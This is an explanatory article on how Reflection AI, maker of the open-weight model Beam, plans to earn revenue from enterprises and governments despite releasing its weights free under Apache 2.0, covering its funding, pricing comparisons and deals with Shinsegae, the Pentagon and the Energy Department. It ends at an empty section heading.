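# How Reflection AI plans to earn money while giving its model weights away

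## What is Reflection AI, and what does it give away?

Reflection AI is an artificial intelligence company in New York. It trains large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and publishes the finished models for anyone to download. Misha Laskin, its chief executive, and Ioannis Antonoglou, its president and chief technology officer, founded it in March 2024 after leaving Google DeepMind. Reflection's first model, Beam, came out in October 2026. The company expects to earn its income from large enterprises and from governments that want AI systems under their own control.

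### From coding agents to an open model

Both founders specialise in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by having it attempt tasks and adjusting its behaviour according to how each result scores. Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as one of its founding engineers, according to Turing Post (2026), an AI industry newsletter that interviewed him. He worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and later led post-training for Gemini, Google's family of language models. Post-training teaches a model that only continues text to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Laskin led Gemini's work on reward models, which score another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.

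The two thought that language models knew a little about everything but could not yet finish a piece of work dependably, and that reinforcement learning could fix this. They worked out of public view for a year. When the company introduced itself in March 2025, it planned to build an autonomous coding system and then extend the method to other work done on a computer. The company did not pitch openness, and Lightspeed, one of the main investors, did not mention it when announcing its investment. The company's first product, a tool called Asimov for understanding large codebases, followed in July 2025.

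By October 2025 the company said it was building "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". According to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of an interview that month, Laskin presented it as an American version of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose downloadable models had come close to the best American ones. Antonoglou gave Turing Post a technical reason for the change. Reinforcement learning improves an existing model, so a lab that wants to practise it at the frontier needs a very strong base model. In his view no Western lab had published one, and Meta's Llama 4 was too weak, so Reflection would have to build its own. On its research page, the company also argues for openness on principle, as a way to stop a few from capturing the power of superintelligence.

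This change delayed revenue. Turing Post observed that a company with a coding tool can charge customers early and improve the product as it goes, while a company building a base model competes with the richest labs and spends heavily before it has anything to offer. Antonoglou accepted the delay, saying in the interview that the company was focused on building the models and that applications would follow.

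The model also took longer than planned. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Reflection had missed its first target of early 2026, and moved its median estimate for the release to January 2027. Heath reported in *Inside Reflection* (2026) that Antonoglou still hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" by the end of the year. Reflection released the model, Beam, about three months before FutureSearch's estimated date, but it fell short of Antonoglou's hope because Reflection itself ranked a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, above it.

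### Funding

Investors have funded the company through this period. The table uses Turing Post's list of funding rounds, with investors added from other coverage. A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, either before their new money goes in ("pre-money") or after ("post-money").

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, disclosed March 2025 | $25 million | Not disclosed | Sequoia Capital, CRV | Amount disclosed |
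| Series A, disclosed March 2025 | $105 million | About $545 million | Lightspeed, CRV | Amount disclosed; valuation reported by Reuters from PitchBook data |
| Series B, October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion post-money | Nvidia, DST, Lightspeed, Sequoia and others | Amount announced by the company; valuation from press coverage |
| Series C, spring 2026 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion pre-money | JPMorgan | Valuation confirmed by Laskin; amount and investor only reported |

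According to Adhimi, the company itself announced the $2 billion it raised in October 2025, in *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence*. Open Source For You's *Reflection AI Secures $2B To Challenge OpenAI, Anthropic, And DeepSeek* also lists the Singaporean state fund GIC, Citi and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as investors. Nvidia, which makes the chips Reflection trains on, has invested $800 million, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

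The 2026 round is the least well documented. Laskin confirmed the $25 billion valuation on CNBC on April 23, and Reflection AI lists that interview among the announcements on its website. The $2.5 billion investment figure comes only from press reports. If it is right, the company was worth $27.5 billion after the investment, the new investors own about 9% of it, and Reflection has raised a little over $4.6 billion in all. Databases disagree on the closing date, and FutureSearch places the round in March.

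When Laskin confirmed that valuation, Reflection had not published any models. In March 2026, Turing Post found nothing on Reflection's account on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Investors had tripled the company's value in about six months based on its team and its plan, so the $25 billion valuation is not evidence that customers will pay.

### Open weights and metered access

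A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. They are commonly described as the model's brains (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text and performs tasks well. Running the model is called inference. A computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and converts the result back into text. Anyone who has the weights and strong enough hardware can do this without the developer's help or knowledge.

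OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed labs keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control. Customers send requests through an API, an interface between their software and the lab's, and the lab bills them by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In mid-2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of three models it introduced then, according to the newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer would cost 5 cents for the input and 6 cents for the output. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, design or training data.

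The lab can charge well above what the electricity and chips for each token cost it, because nobody else can run that model. A dissatisfied customer would have to switch to a different one. The margin on each token helps pay for training the next model.

An open-weight developer gives up that exclusive position. In a letter arguing for open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) defined them as models that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. Several hosts can therefore sell the same model. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, four providers offered it on the first day through OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that all four charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. Such competition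 pushes the price towards the cost of running the model and leaves little for whoever trained it.

Publishing the weights still has a commercial attraction. In July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It planned to publish the weights that month. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* pointed out that this would let other organisations host the model. This way, a lab can reach users it lacks the capacity to serve, though the hosts collect the fees.

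News coverage often calls these models "open source", which can mislead. In ordinary software, the source code is what a programmer needs to rebuild the program. The equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code, and most open-weight developers publish neither. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, is an exception and releases its training data along with its weights, but Reflection does not release its training data.

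### Beam

Reflection unveiled Beam on October 5, 2026, while final safety tests were still under way. At first only selected users from a waiting list could try it. The company put the weights on Hugging Face on October 16.

Beam works with text only and can take in up to a million tokens in one request. It has 501 billion parameters, but only 23 billion are active at a time because it is a "mixture of experts", a model containing many sub-networks. For each token, a small routing component picks the few sub-networks that will process it, which keeps the computation per token low. The hardware still has to keep all of them ready, because a different token may need different ones. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights fill about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Anyone who downloads Beam for free therefore still has to buy or rent a server with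 several data-centre chips to use it at full size.

Much of what Reflection published with the weights lowers this running cost or helps users adapt the model. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, described the following:

- Compressed versions of the weights. They store each number in fewer bits, which saves memory at some loss of quality.
- Fine-tuning recipes, which are code templates for training Beam further on a user's own data or tasks. Tools for measuring how such changes affect the model's abilities and its safety guardrails come with them.
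- A small "drafter" model. It guesses the next few tokens quickly, and Beam then checks the guesses together, which takes less time than writing each token itself.
- Ready-made configurations for several popular serving engines, the programs that run a model for many users at once.
- Fused kernels, pieces of low-level code that merge several calculations into one to speed up inference.

Reflection was generous here, because adapting a new model to a serving engine can take considerable work, and a company that hoped to make its money from hosting fees might have left that work to its competitors.

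The company did not release the complete training data or the full training pipeline, meaning the software and procedures that produced the weights. A year earlier, in October 2025, Laskin told the news site TechCrunch that Reflection would release weights for public use and keep datasets and pipelines largely proprietary, according to Turing Post. Users can therefore change Beam, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or examine everything it learned from.

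Few users could afford to rebuild Beam even if they had the training pipeline. Constantin (2026) reports the company's training figures in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*. Reflection first trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. It then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Only a handful of organisations have equipment on that scale, and most of them are Reflection's competitors. The typical user therefore loses little when Reflection keeps the pipeline private, and the company protects its means of making a successor to Beam.

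### What the licence permits

Beam's weights are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which software developers have used since 2004. Anyone may use, copy, modify and distribute the work free of charge, permanently and worldwide. The licence also covers any of the contributors' patents that the work would otherwise infringe, but anyone who sues, claiming that the work infringes their own patents, loses this patent licence. Whoever passes the work on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Nobody may use Reflection's trademarks to suggest its endorsement, and users get no warranty.

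Anyone can download Beam, run it for any purpose and publish an altered version without asking or telling Reflection. A company can install Beam on its own servers, fine-tune it on confidential records and sell products that include it, without owing Reflection a fee or a share of the revenue. It can also keep its altered model secret or sell it under its own terms. When Arcee, a San Francisco laboratory, released a model under Apache 2.0, VentureBeat likewise noted that anyone from an independent developer to a large enterprise could customise it and use it commercially.

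The rights that matter most to Reflection's income are those of rival cloud hosts. A rival host can run the published weights with Reflection's own serving configurations, charge by the token and keep everything it earns. The conditions on redistributing the model hardly affect such a host, because its customers receive answers rather than a copy of the model. Baseten, a hosting company that partners with Reflection, sets its own price for Beam, according to Marshall.

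Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires anyone who builds a product on the model to display the model's name, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service. Meta can use that second clause to ask large hosts for money. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence has no such clause, and Reflection cannot add one later because the rights it granted are irrevocable. It can still put stricter terms on its next model.

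Reflection runs its own hosted service, which is free within daily limits during its public beta. The company was still deciding what to charge when it published the weights. Whatever price it chooses, another host can offer the same model for less.

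## What would a company pay for if the weights are free?

Any host can undercut Reflection on metered access to Beam, so the company needs something else to sell. According to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), Laskin thought few companies would adopt a raw model without support. Reflection would therefore build tools for testing it, customising it and running agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. His intended customers were large enterprises, governments and fast-growing startups that already spent heavily on closed APIs.

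### Why a company might want its own model

Constantin reported that when Reflection unveiled Beam, Laskin said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." A company that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines, change it, and keep using it whatever happens to the developer. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, Reflection's AI governance lead, compared this to owning rather than renting and warned that a closed provider can change the terms of access.

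In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to corporate clients who described an "almost allergic reaction" to the change. Some large firms then restricted their use of Fable, according to *AI数据隐私担忧升温* (李), an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays reporting by The Information. Nvidia limited Fable to less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own open model, Nemotron, to monitor its supply chain. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman had long run open models on servers with no internet connection.

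The closed labs have responded to concerns about data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on enterprise customers' data. OpenAI also offers to retain none of it, and Palantir, one of the loudest critics of the labs' data practices, took access to GPT-6 Astra on those terms. Google and SpaceXAI have gone further by agreeing to put closed models on customers' premises through the computer maker Dell. Nvidia's technology protects both the SpaceXAI models' weights and the customer's data on such machines. A company that worries only about where its data goes can therefore stay with a closed model. A company needs open weights if it wants to rework the model itself or be sure that nobody can withdraw it.

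Laskin named two uses that bring enterprises to open models. One is to replace a closed model that works well but costs too much. In *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, Jeffrey Morgan (2026) describes a financial technology company that used up 60% of its annual budget three months into a contract for a frontier model, a pace that would exhaust the budget in five months. Morgan has an interest in such stories because he runs Ollama, which makes software for open models.

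To lower the cost of using Beam, Reflection penalised it for unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Marshall illustrates the potential saving with two hypothetical models. One costs $1 per million tokens and needs 30,000 to fix a bug, so the fix costs 3 cents. The other costs $2 per million but needs only 10,000, so the fix costs 2 cents. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports Reflection's claim that Beam is three to four times as efficient as rival Western open models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also found early signs of unusual efficiency. However, Reflection's chart of scores against tokens omits DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for efficiency.

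The other use is to get better results on data that closed models were never trained on, such as a manufacturer's machine logs or an insurer's claims files. Both uses take a lot of customisation. Open weights make that possible but not easy, and Reflection's income depends on customers finding it hard enough to pay for help.

Reflection also appeals to firms that avoid Chinese models. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western buyers who do not want those models or cannot use them. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Laskin's reasons for avoiding them are legal exposure, compliance risk and doubts about where the training data came from. In *The Open Source AI Model For The West*, a November 2025 Core Memory podcast interview, he argued more broadly that open models can match those of the closed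 labs and that the West needs them to.

It is hard to tell how many buyers this describes. Many American companies already use Chinese models because they are cheap, and when Beam came out, Chinese labs made most of the top open models on OpenRouter. Developers' traffic there may not reflect what banks and defence contractors choose, but those buyers can also use American open models from Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. Beam gives them less reassurance about training data than its American origin suggests, because Reflection keeps most of that data private. They do get an American supplier that can sign a contract and be held to it.

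### The four layers

Reflection AI describes "a full AI stack" of four layers on its solutions page. The page lists no prices and does not mark which parts cost money, so the third column below is an inference from the company's descriptions.

| Layer | What is free | What Reflection could charge for | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | Beam's weights | Hosted access, billed by the token | None as of October 16, 2026; free during the beta |
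| Open core AI stack: software for customising the model and running agents | The open-source software, including fine-tuning recipes and serving configurations | Support contracts; extra features for security or administration | None |
| AI factory: the computing site and the operations that run the stack at scale | Nothing evident, since hardware and power cost money | Design, computing capacity, day-to-day operation | None |
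| AI solutions: applications and integrations built on the factory | Nothing evident | Licences and project work | None from Reflection |

Software companies often use "open core" to mean a free basic product with paid extras. Reflection has already given away part of what it could have sold as extras. In 2025, Laskin spoke of building evaluation and customisation tools on top of the model, but Beam came with such tools for free. This should bring Beam more users, but it makes the paid business rely more on the upper two layers, which need staff and equipment for each customer.

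### An illustration: an insurer runs Beam itself

Suppose an insurer wants to run Beam on its own servers to read claims. The numbers here are illustrative, not from a real customer. The chips must hold all 501 billion of Beam's parameters, so the memory needed is 501 billion times the number of bytes used to store each one.

| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | Nvidia B300 chips needed (288 GB each) | Nvidia H200 chips needed (141 GB each) |
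|---|---|---|---|
| One byte | 501 GB | 2 | 4 |
| Half a byte | 250.5 GB | 1 | 2 |

These are minimums because every request also takes up working memory, which grows with the length of the text. A single B300 holding the half-byte version would have less than 38 GB left for requests. An insurer with many employees would more likely use a standard server of eight chips.

If the insurer rents those eight chips at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, it pays about $280,000 a year. Counting only output tokens, the same money buys 9.3 billion tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million, or 66 billion at the $4.25 that hosts asked for Muse Spark Open. The insurer would have to generate about 300 tokens a second around the clock for renting to be cheaper than the closed model, and about 2,100 a second for it to be cheaper than the host. Many companies have less work than that. A host is the cheap option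 for them, and Reflection has the least pricing power in hosting.

Hosting is the insurer's first job. The free configurations get Beam running, but someone still has to spread the load across chips, control access and fix breakdowns. The insurer also becomes responsible for security. *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) cites an IBM finding that more than 20% of organisations reported breaches aimed at AI models or applications. Reflection, Dell or a cloud company could charge to install and operate the system.

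Fine-tuning needs more hardware. A common way of training every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores the weights, the latest corrections to them and running averages of earlier corrections. For Beam that is roughly 8 terabytes, or 28 B300 chips. Another method needs less hardware because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Either way, the insurer must choose good examples, and if it uses reinforcement learning it must also build a reliable way to score the model's attempts. A badly designed score can ruin the result. Antonoglou told Marshall that a model penalised "naively" for its token use learns not to solve the task. Reflection has more experience of this than most consultancies, so its help is easiest to justify here.

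The insurer then tests the altered model on claims that were not in the training data, and repeats the tests whenever its forms or rules change. When Reflection publishes a successor to Beam, the extra weights trained for the old model will not fit the new one. The insurer can keep the old model or pay to have the new one tuned and tested, which could bring Reflection repeat business.

### Who answers for an altered model

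Testing has to cover safeguards as well as accuracy. Fine-tuning a model on harmless claims files can still weaken its refusals of dangerous requests, because fine-tuning changes the model's behavior in general. A closed lab can watch the traffic on its own servers and correct the fault for every customer at once. Reflection cannot see what happens on an insurer's machines, and Kostanyan acknowledges that nobody can recall weights once they are released.

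The practical responsibility therefore falls on the company that alters and deploys the model, especially since Beam's licence has no warranty. Rob Gregory, security chief at the cybersecurity adviser Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility, right?" Reflection could take back some of that responsibility through a paid support contract.

The free measuring tools that Deutscher described help with part of this work. A customer can run them before and after fine-tuning to see which guardrails have weakened. The customer must still decide how much weakening to accept, repair the model if necessary, and add its own filters or human checks.

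### What Reflection has on sale

Asimov, the code-comprehension agent, is the only Reflection product with a price estimate. It answers questions such as how a company's login system works, and cites the lines of code, changes or chat messages behind each answer. According to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025), Laskin presented it as a cure for the "amnesia" of coding agents that lose context between sessions. Asimov keeps customers' data in their own infrastructure, so Reflection was already selling control over data before it had its own model.

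Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the price of Asimov at $15,000 to $25,000 per user in *Design Partnerships Fuel Enterprise Adoption*. Its profile of Reflection AI says the company sells annual licences. Sacra also describes first sales to teams of 5 to 20 engineers, so a first contract would bring in $75,000 to $500,000 a year, with more from extra users, integrations and premium support. These figures show what Reflection might charge, not how much it has sold. Reflection does not list Asimov on its solutions page, so the product may no longer be central to its plans.

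The free beta of the hosted Beam service can show whether developers like the model but gives little sign of what they would pay.

Reflection could use Dell to reach companies that want to run models on their own premises. Dell Technologies (2026) announced in May that Reflection's models were "coming on-premises" to its AI Factory, a range of servers, software and services built with Nvidia. Dell says the range has more than 5,000 customers, far more than a young company could reach alone. But the announcement came five months before Beam existed and included no price or terms. Dell also offers DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models for the same machines. Reflection's nationality sets it apart from these, and in Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era*, a Dell vice president stressed the value of a domestic option.

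More organisations value that kind of control than have made it a near-term priority. Fierce Network cites an NTT Data survey in which 95% of organisations called private and sovereign AI important, but 29% had made sovereign AI a concrete near-term priority. Neither Reflection's solutions page nor Dell's announcement names a company that pays for Reflection's products. The Dell customers in Fierce Network's coverage, such as Samsung and Eli Lilly, have no stated connection with Reflection.

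### Competitors with the same weights

Besides selling metered access to Beam, rivals such as cloud hosts and consultancies can charge the insurer for installation, tuning and upkeep, again without owing Reflection anything. These firms often already have a contract with the customer, and they can recommend whichever model suits the job. Unlike them, Reflection has to recover the cost of training Beam from its fees.

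Application makers pose a similar problem. Sacra's *Reflection AI must prioritize enterprise workflows* points out that coding products such as Cursor and Replit grew quickly on other companies' models, and that free models make it harder to charge extra for coding features. Reflection's own Asimov also runs on third-party models, according to FutureSearch. If Reflection could build a product worth $15,000 a user without its own model, other companies can build one on Beam.

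Reflection's strongest selling point is its expertise. It knows what went into Beam and still has the private data and training pipeline, so it can trace a weakness to its source or retrain the model in ways a consultancy cannot. That matters most for demanding customisation and much less for ordinary hosting. Early access has been worth little so far, because Beam's first users got it only eleven days before everyone else and a large company may take months to approve a supplier. Reflection could hold back future models for longer, but that would make it less open. Support from the developer may also reassure a cautious buyer, though only if Reflection can staff it as well as the large consultancies do.

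TBPN Digest calls the plan "Red Hat-style", after the company that built a large business on Linux, a free operating system. Red Hat sells subscriptions to a tested version of Linux, with security fixes and support. Oracle has sold support for a near-copy since 2006, but Red Hat still prospered, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. A company can therefore succeed even when competitors sell support for its free product, because large companies will pay a supplier they trust to keep a critical system working.

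The comparison with Red Hat is weaker on costs. Thousands of programmers at many companies write Linux, so Red Hat pays for only a share of the work, whereas Reflection pays the full cost of each model. Red Hat's customers also need regular security fixes, and many run software that its maker has certified for Red Hat's version of Linux. Model weights don't need monthly patches, and a company can replace Beam with a rival model if it is willing to repeat its tuning and tests. To earn subscriptions like Red Hat's, Reflection would have to keep releasing models worth upgrading to, or run systems that customers would find hard to move elsewhere.

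## What does Reflection offer governments, and what has been signed?

Reflection's largest plans to run systems itself involve governments. It offers them "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state controls, typically on infrastructure within its own jurisdiction. On its solutions page, it promises public-sector customers "full control over governance, security, and long-term operation". Between March and May 2026, it reached agreements with a South Korean conglomerate, the Pentagon and the US Department of Energy. None of the parties has published what Reflection would earn.

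### Why open weights appeal to states

Open weights give a government the same protection they give a company. Nobody can withdraw the copy it holds, and it can run that copy on a network with no internet connection. A government that relies on a closed lab also faces a political risk of being cut off, because the lab's home government might order the lab to stop serving foreigners.

Closed labs can serve isolated networks too, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified systems. Open weights matter more for what the customer may do with the model. In a July letter to the defence secretary, US senator Warren (2026) described the Pentagon's litigation with Anthropic. The department wanted to remove contract terms that barred it from using Anthropic's Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Beam's licence contains no such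 terms. Warren thinks permitting every lawful use invites abuse, but a defence ministry may see the same freedom as a reason to choose an open model.

### The three agreements

| Partner | Date in 2026 | Scope | Legal status | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinsegae Group, South Korea | March 16 | A 250-megawatt data centre and a cloud service for Korean companies and agencies | Memorandum of understanding; joint venture planned | Project cost of at least 10 trillion won (about $6.8 billion); Reflection's income undisclosed |
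| US Department of Defense | May 1 | AI for classified networks, with seven other suppliers | "Agreement"; text unpublished | Undisclosed |
| US Department of Energy | May 22 | Models for 17 national laboratories | Memorandum of understanding | Undisclosed |

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent that usually doesn't oblige either side to pay. FutureSearch describes Reflection's government deals as "All memoranda, none priced", although the Pentagon has not disclosed what kind of document it signed. Reflection has not announced a paid contract under any of the three deals. When the company unveiled Beam in October, Forlini still described the two American agreements as partnerships to supply models.

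### The Korean data centre

Shinsegae is a retail conglomerate that owns the E-mart supermarkets. Its chairman, Chung Yong-jin, signed the memorandum with Laskin in San Francisco, and they agreed to form a joint venture by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026). DigitalToday's *Shinsegae Group kicks off two track AI strategy with agents and infrastructure* reports an estimated cost of at least 10 trillion won and a target of starting construction before 2030. Shinsegae calls the project Korea's largest AI data centre, but that depends on what is counted. BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Korean internet company Naver plans to reach 270 megawatts at its Sejong site.

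According to the joint press release, Reflection AI's *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026), Shinsegae is responsible for the building, land, power, permits and financing, and Reflection for the chips, models and engineering. Oladimeji (2026), in *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center*, adds that Reflection will design and operate the equipment inside the data center. Shinsegae or the joint venture would therefore probably own the site, but the partners have not announced their shares in the venture.

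It is less clear who will pay for the chips. The Wall Street Journal's headline described Reflection as about to "spend billions" in Korea, and Reflection has the supply deal with Nvidia, but the memorandum makes Shinsegae responsible for financing. Most likely, Reflection will obtain the chips and Shinsegae, the joint venture or their lenders will pay for them. BizHanKook expected the partners to work out the financing only after setting up the joint venture.

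Reflection could charge for designing and operating the equipment, tuning models to Korean and building applications. It could also share the joint venture's profits from cloud services. In April, the partners still had to work out the details of the business model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*.

The 10 trillion won is the cost of creating the site, not Reflection's revenue, and most of it would go to builders, equipment makers and Nvidia. Even if Reflection bought the chips and billed the joint venture for them, it would have to pass most of that money to Nvidia. It might also have to invest its own money to get a stake in the venture. Its income would depend on the fees it negotiates and on how many Korean customers rent the finished capacity.

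Shinsegae still has to find the money. BizHanKook puts E-mart's operating profit for 2025 at 322.5 billion won, so the data centre would cost at least 31 times that profit. In *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로…이마트 자금력이 시험대*, 김 (2026) likewise treats E-mart's finances as the test of Chung's new ventures, which also include hotels and entertainment. The final bill could exceed 10 trillion won, judging by a rival project. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced a plan to expand Naver's AI factory in Sejong to 200 megawatts. The investment firm Brookfield may provide up to $9 billion for it under a nonbinding term sheet, and Naver would pay the rest.

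In September, Shinsegae said the partners were still setting up the joint venture and choosing a site (Lee, 2026, *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington*). On December 4, when the partners had less than a month left to meet their own deadline for the joint venture, the Korean newspaper Edaily reported that Shinsegae was pursuing the data centre alongside a new investment in an AI company founded by Jeff Bezos.

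On April 6 Shinsegae signed a memorandum with OpenAI to build a shopping agent, but eleven days later it suspended those talks to concentrate on Reflection. This is one sign of its commitment to Reflection, but it also shows how easily Shinsegae can walk away from a memorandum. Shinsegae and Reflection now plan to apply AI to sourcing, ordering, pricing, logistics, inventory and customer management at E-mart. This could bring Reflection paid work sooner than the data centre, since it needs no new site.

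### The Pentagon and the Energy Department

The Pentagon announced its agreements with Reflection and seven other suppliers in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The others are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight will deploy their AI for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which is for more restricted systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the tools.

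The department gave no price or minimum order. It also said it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor, so Reflection may have to compete with the other seven for work. Any payment would probably be for installing Beam on secure networks, adapting it and keeping it running.

Warren asked why the department had chosen a company that had not released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, which the Financial Times named among the potential investors in Reflection's 2026 funding round, according to DigitalToday. Warren's question is not evidence that he influenced the award. Her point about the missing model matters more for Reflection's business. The agreement shows that the Pentagon was interested in the company, but Beam came out five months later, so the agreement cannot show that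 the Pentagon was satisfied with it.

The Energy Department's agreement concerns the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI and quantum computing to speed up research. Hansen confirms in *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding. Reflection will supply models that the department can customise for its own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection will also use the department's computing power on Genesis projects, which may save the company money but is not income.

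Laskin told Axios, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model," arguing that scientists need full access to a model to understand and customise it. Full access does let researchers examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, but the Department of Energy evidently sees a use for closed models too. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the earlier partners in the same programme.

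The Department of Energy (2026) also has another open-weight partner, Arcee. In August, it launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science and chose Arcee to help develop the first one. It invited other organisations to contribute models too, which should have "transparent provenance". Reflection may find that hard to provide while it keeps most of its training data private.

### Support from Washington

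The Trump administration has favoured American open models since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for a supportive environment for them. The plan said open models could become global standards and therefore had strategic value. That month President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

Reflection's Korean memorandum was the first partnership under the export programme. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the signing and promised to "actively support" the project, according to Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI*. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised it in March and again in September at a Washington event where Laskin and Chung appeared. Their support may help with introductions and permits, but neither official promised money.

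On July 24, 2026, Reflection joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Dell and other companies and organisations in signing an industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They conceded that modified versions of released models are hard to trace, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, whoever trained it.

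According to FutureSearch, the White House went further in August and exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release. FutureSearch doesn't give the exemption's terms or cite an official text, so it remains unconfirmed. If the exemption exists, it removes a possible delay for Reflection's future models, but also for open models from Nvidia, Meta and Arcee.

### How much independence does a buyer gain?

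Reflection and Shinsegae promised Korea "fully sovereign frontier capabilities" and a new standard of technological self-sufficiency. One objection is that Korea would still rely on an American company for better models, because its copy of Beam will fall behind even if nobody can withdraw it. Reflection compared Beam's test scores with those of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that its developer had already replaced by the time Beam appeared. Korea would also need Nvidia's chips to build the site and to renew it, and the US government controls exports of the most advanced ones.

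Laskin has used a similar argument against China. He compared open models to a Trojan horse that brings in a supplier's chips, software and applications, and said Reflection wanted to keep other countries from depending on Chinese infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to an American open model that comes with American chips and an American operator. *Nvidia-Backed Startup Plans Billion-Dollar AI Fortress in South Korea* (Curry, 2026) describes the deal as another example of Nvidia investing in companies that then use its chips.

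The Korean plan also leaves unclear who would be in control. The Korean party to the memorandum is a private retailer, although Axios called the plan a partnership with South Korea. If Reflection operates the equipment, its staff may have access to the systems that hold Korean customers' data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if it is stored abroad. Technical safeguards could limit Reflection's access, but the partners have not described any.

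Reema Bhattacharya, head of Asia research at the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, said in The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026) that full self-sufficiency in AI was "not a realistic goal for most Asian countries in the near term". She saw governments trying instead to become less vulnerable while the United States and China dominate models, chips and talent. Open weights help them do that, but how much depends on who runs the models.

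| Arrangement | What the buyer loses if the American supplier withdraws | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the lab's servers | The model, at once | Its own data |
| Beam at a site that Reflection operates | Operating staff, support and new versions | The weights, and the chips if it owns them |
| Beam on the state's own servers, with its own staff | New versions and any paid support | A working system |

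In all three cases, somebody eventually has to replace the chips. The buyer can replace Reflection much more easily than Nvidia, because the same chips can run open models from other developers, including Chinese ones. Bhattacharya said most Asian governments did not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, so some may want to keep the option of switching to Chinese models.

A government would be most independent if it ran Beam with its own staff, but it might then never need to pay Reflection. Reflection would earn more by operating the site, as it plans to do in Korea, but the government would then depend on it for daily operations. A government could limit that dependence by owning the chips and having Reflection train local staff to take over, though Reflection would lose the operating fees once they did.

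## Do analysts think the income can cover the costs?

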